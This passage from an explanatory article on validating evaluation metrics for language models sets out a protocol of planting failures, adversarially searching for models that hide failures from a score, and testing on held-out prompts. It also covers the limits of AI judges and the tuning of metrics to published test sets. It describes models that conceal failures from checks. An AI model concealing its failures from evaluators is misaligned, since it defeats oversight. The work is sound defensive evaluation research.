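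Model fees came to about 9 cents per hypothesis, or roughly $18 for all 200 hypotheses about one intervention. That does not include the cost of running the two models to produce tens of thousands of replies.

### A working protocol

A developer can combine these methods in the following order:

1. Write down the claim that the score should support, the failures that would make it false, and a failure budget, meaning how much of each failure is acceptable.
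2. Build models with and without each failure. Vary things that should not matter, and include models that hide the failure or that the method has changed too much. Use the healthy models to set the score's normal range.
3. Plant each failure in growing amounts. If the smallest amount that the score can detect is larger than the budget, find another score.
4. Give someone who did not design the score a fixed amount of time and computing power to find a plausible model that exceeds the budget and stays within the tolerance.
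5. Run an open search on the real model before and after the change, and write a targeted test for each confirmed difference.
6. Test the final model once, on prompts and planted failures that nobody used in the earlier steps.

The shop might decide to accept at most 1% wrong answers to questions about other time limits. To be 95% confident of meeting that limit, it needs 299 new questions with no wrong answers, 473 with one, or 628 with two. It has to choose how many questions to ask beforehand, because someone who keeps adding questions until the result looks good will pass too often.

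The developer also needs a rule for when to retire a metric. A reasonable rule is to stop using a score to support a claim once someone finds a plausible model that stays within the tolerance but exceeds the budget, and confirms this on new prompts. Under this rule, Copy B, with 70% wrong answers, would be reason to stop using the 200-question score as evidence about other time limits. The shop could still use the score to check whether the chatbot remembers its products.

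Building dozens of models is practical at one billion weights, where Dorna and colleagues say an experiment takes about 15 minutes. It is much harder for models as large as those companies release. A developer could do most of this work on a small model and repeat a few of the tests on the large one, although some failures, such as emergent misalignment, appear mainly in large models.

### What these tests can still miss

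Planted failures cover only the problems someone has thought of, and they may be unrealistically easy to find. The judge separated the planted personas from the ordinary model with an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the real interventions. A persona in the instructions affects almost every reply, but a real side effect may be faint or limited to a few subjects. It helps if one team plants the failures and another looks for them without knowing what they are.

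Open search takes less imagination, but its results still depend on the prompts used. It also examines typical replies, so it can miss a failure that affects one reply in a thousand or appears only when a user tries to cause it.

Language models that act as judges may share blind spots. Pope and colleagues repeated their study with two other judges, from Google and OpenAI. All three judges ranked the interventions in the same order but confirmed different numbers of hypotheses. For the ROME edits, the original judge, Qwen, confirmed an average of 29 per prompt collection, while the other two confirmed 14 and 17. Even if the judges had agreed, they could not have confirmed a difference that GPT-5, which wrote the hypotheses in the main experiments, had failed to notice. Counting simple features, such as the share of replies that contain a blank, and having people read a sample of replies would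 provide checks that do not depend on a language model.

Designers can also tune a metric to a published test. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 models so that others could test new metrics on them, but a designer can adjust a metric until it does well on those particular models. The researchers expect to need "newer adversarial model setups" as metrics improve. Keeping some models secret would slow this tuning, but it would also prevent outsiders from checking the results. An independent group could keep each set of models private while using it, then publish it and build a new one.
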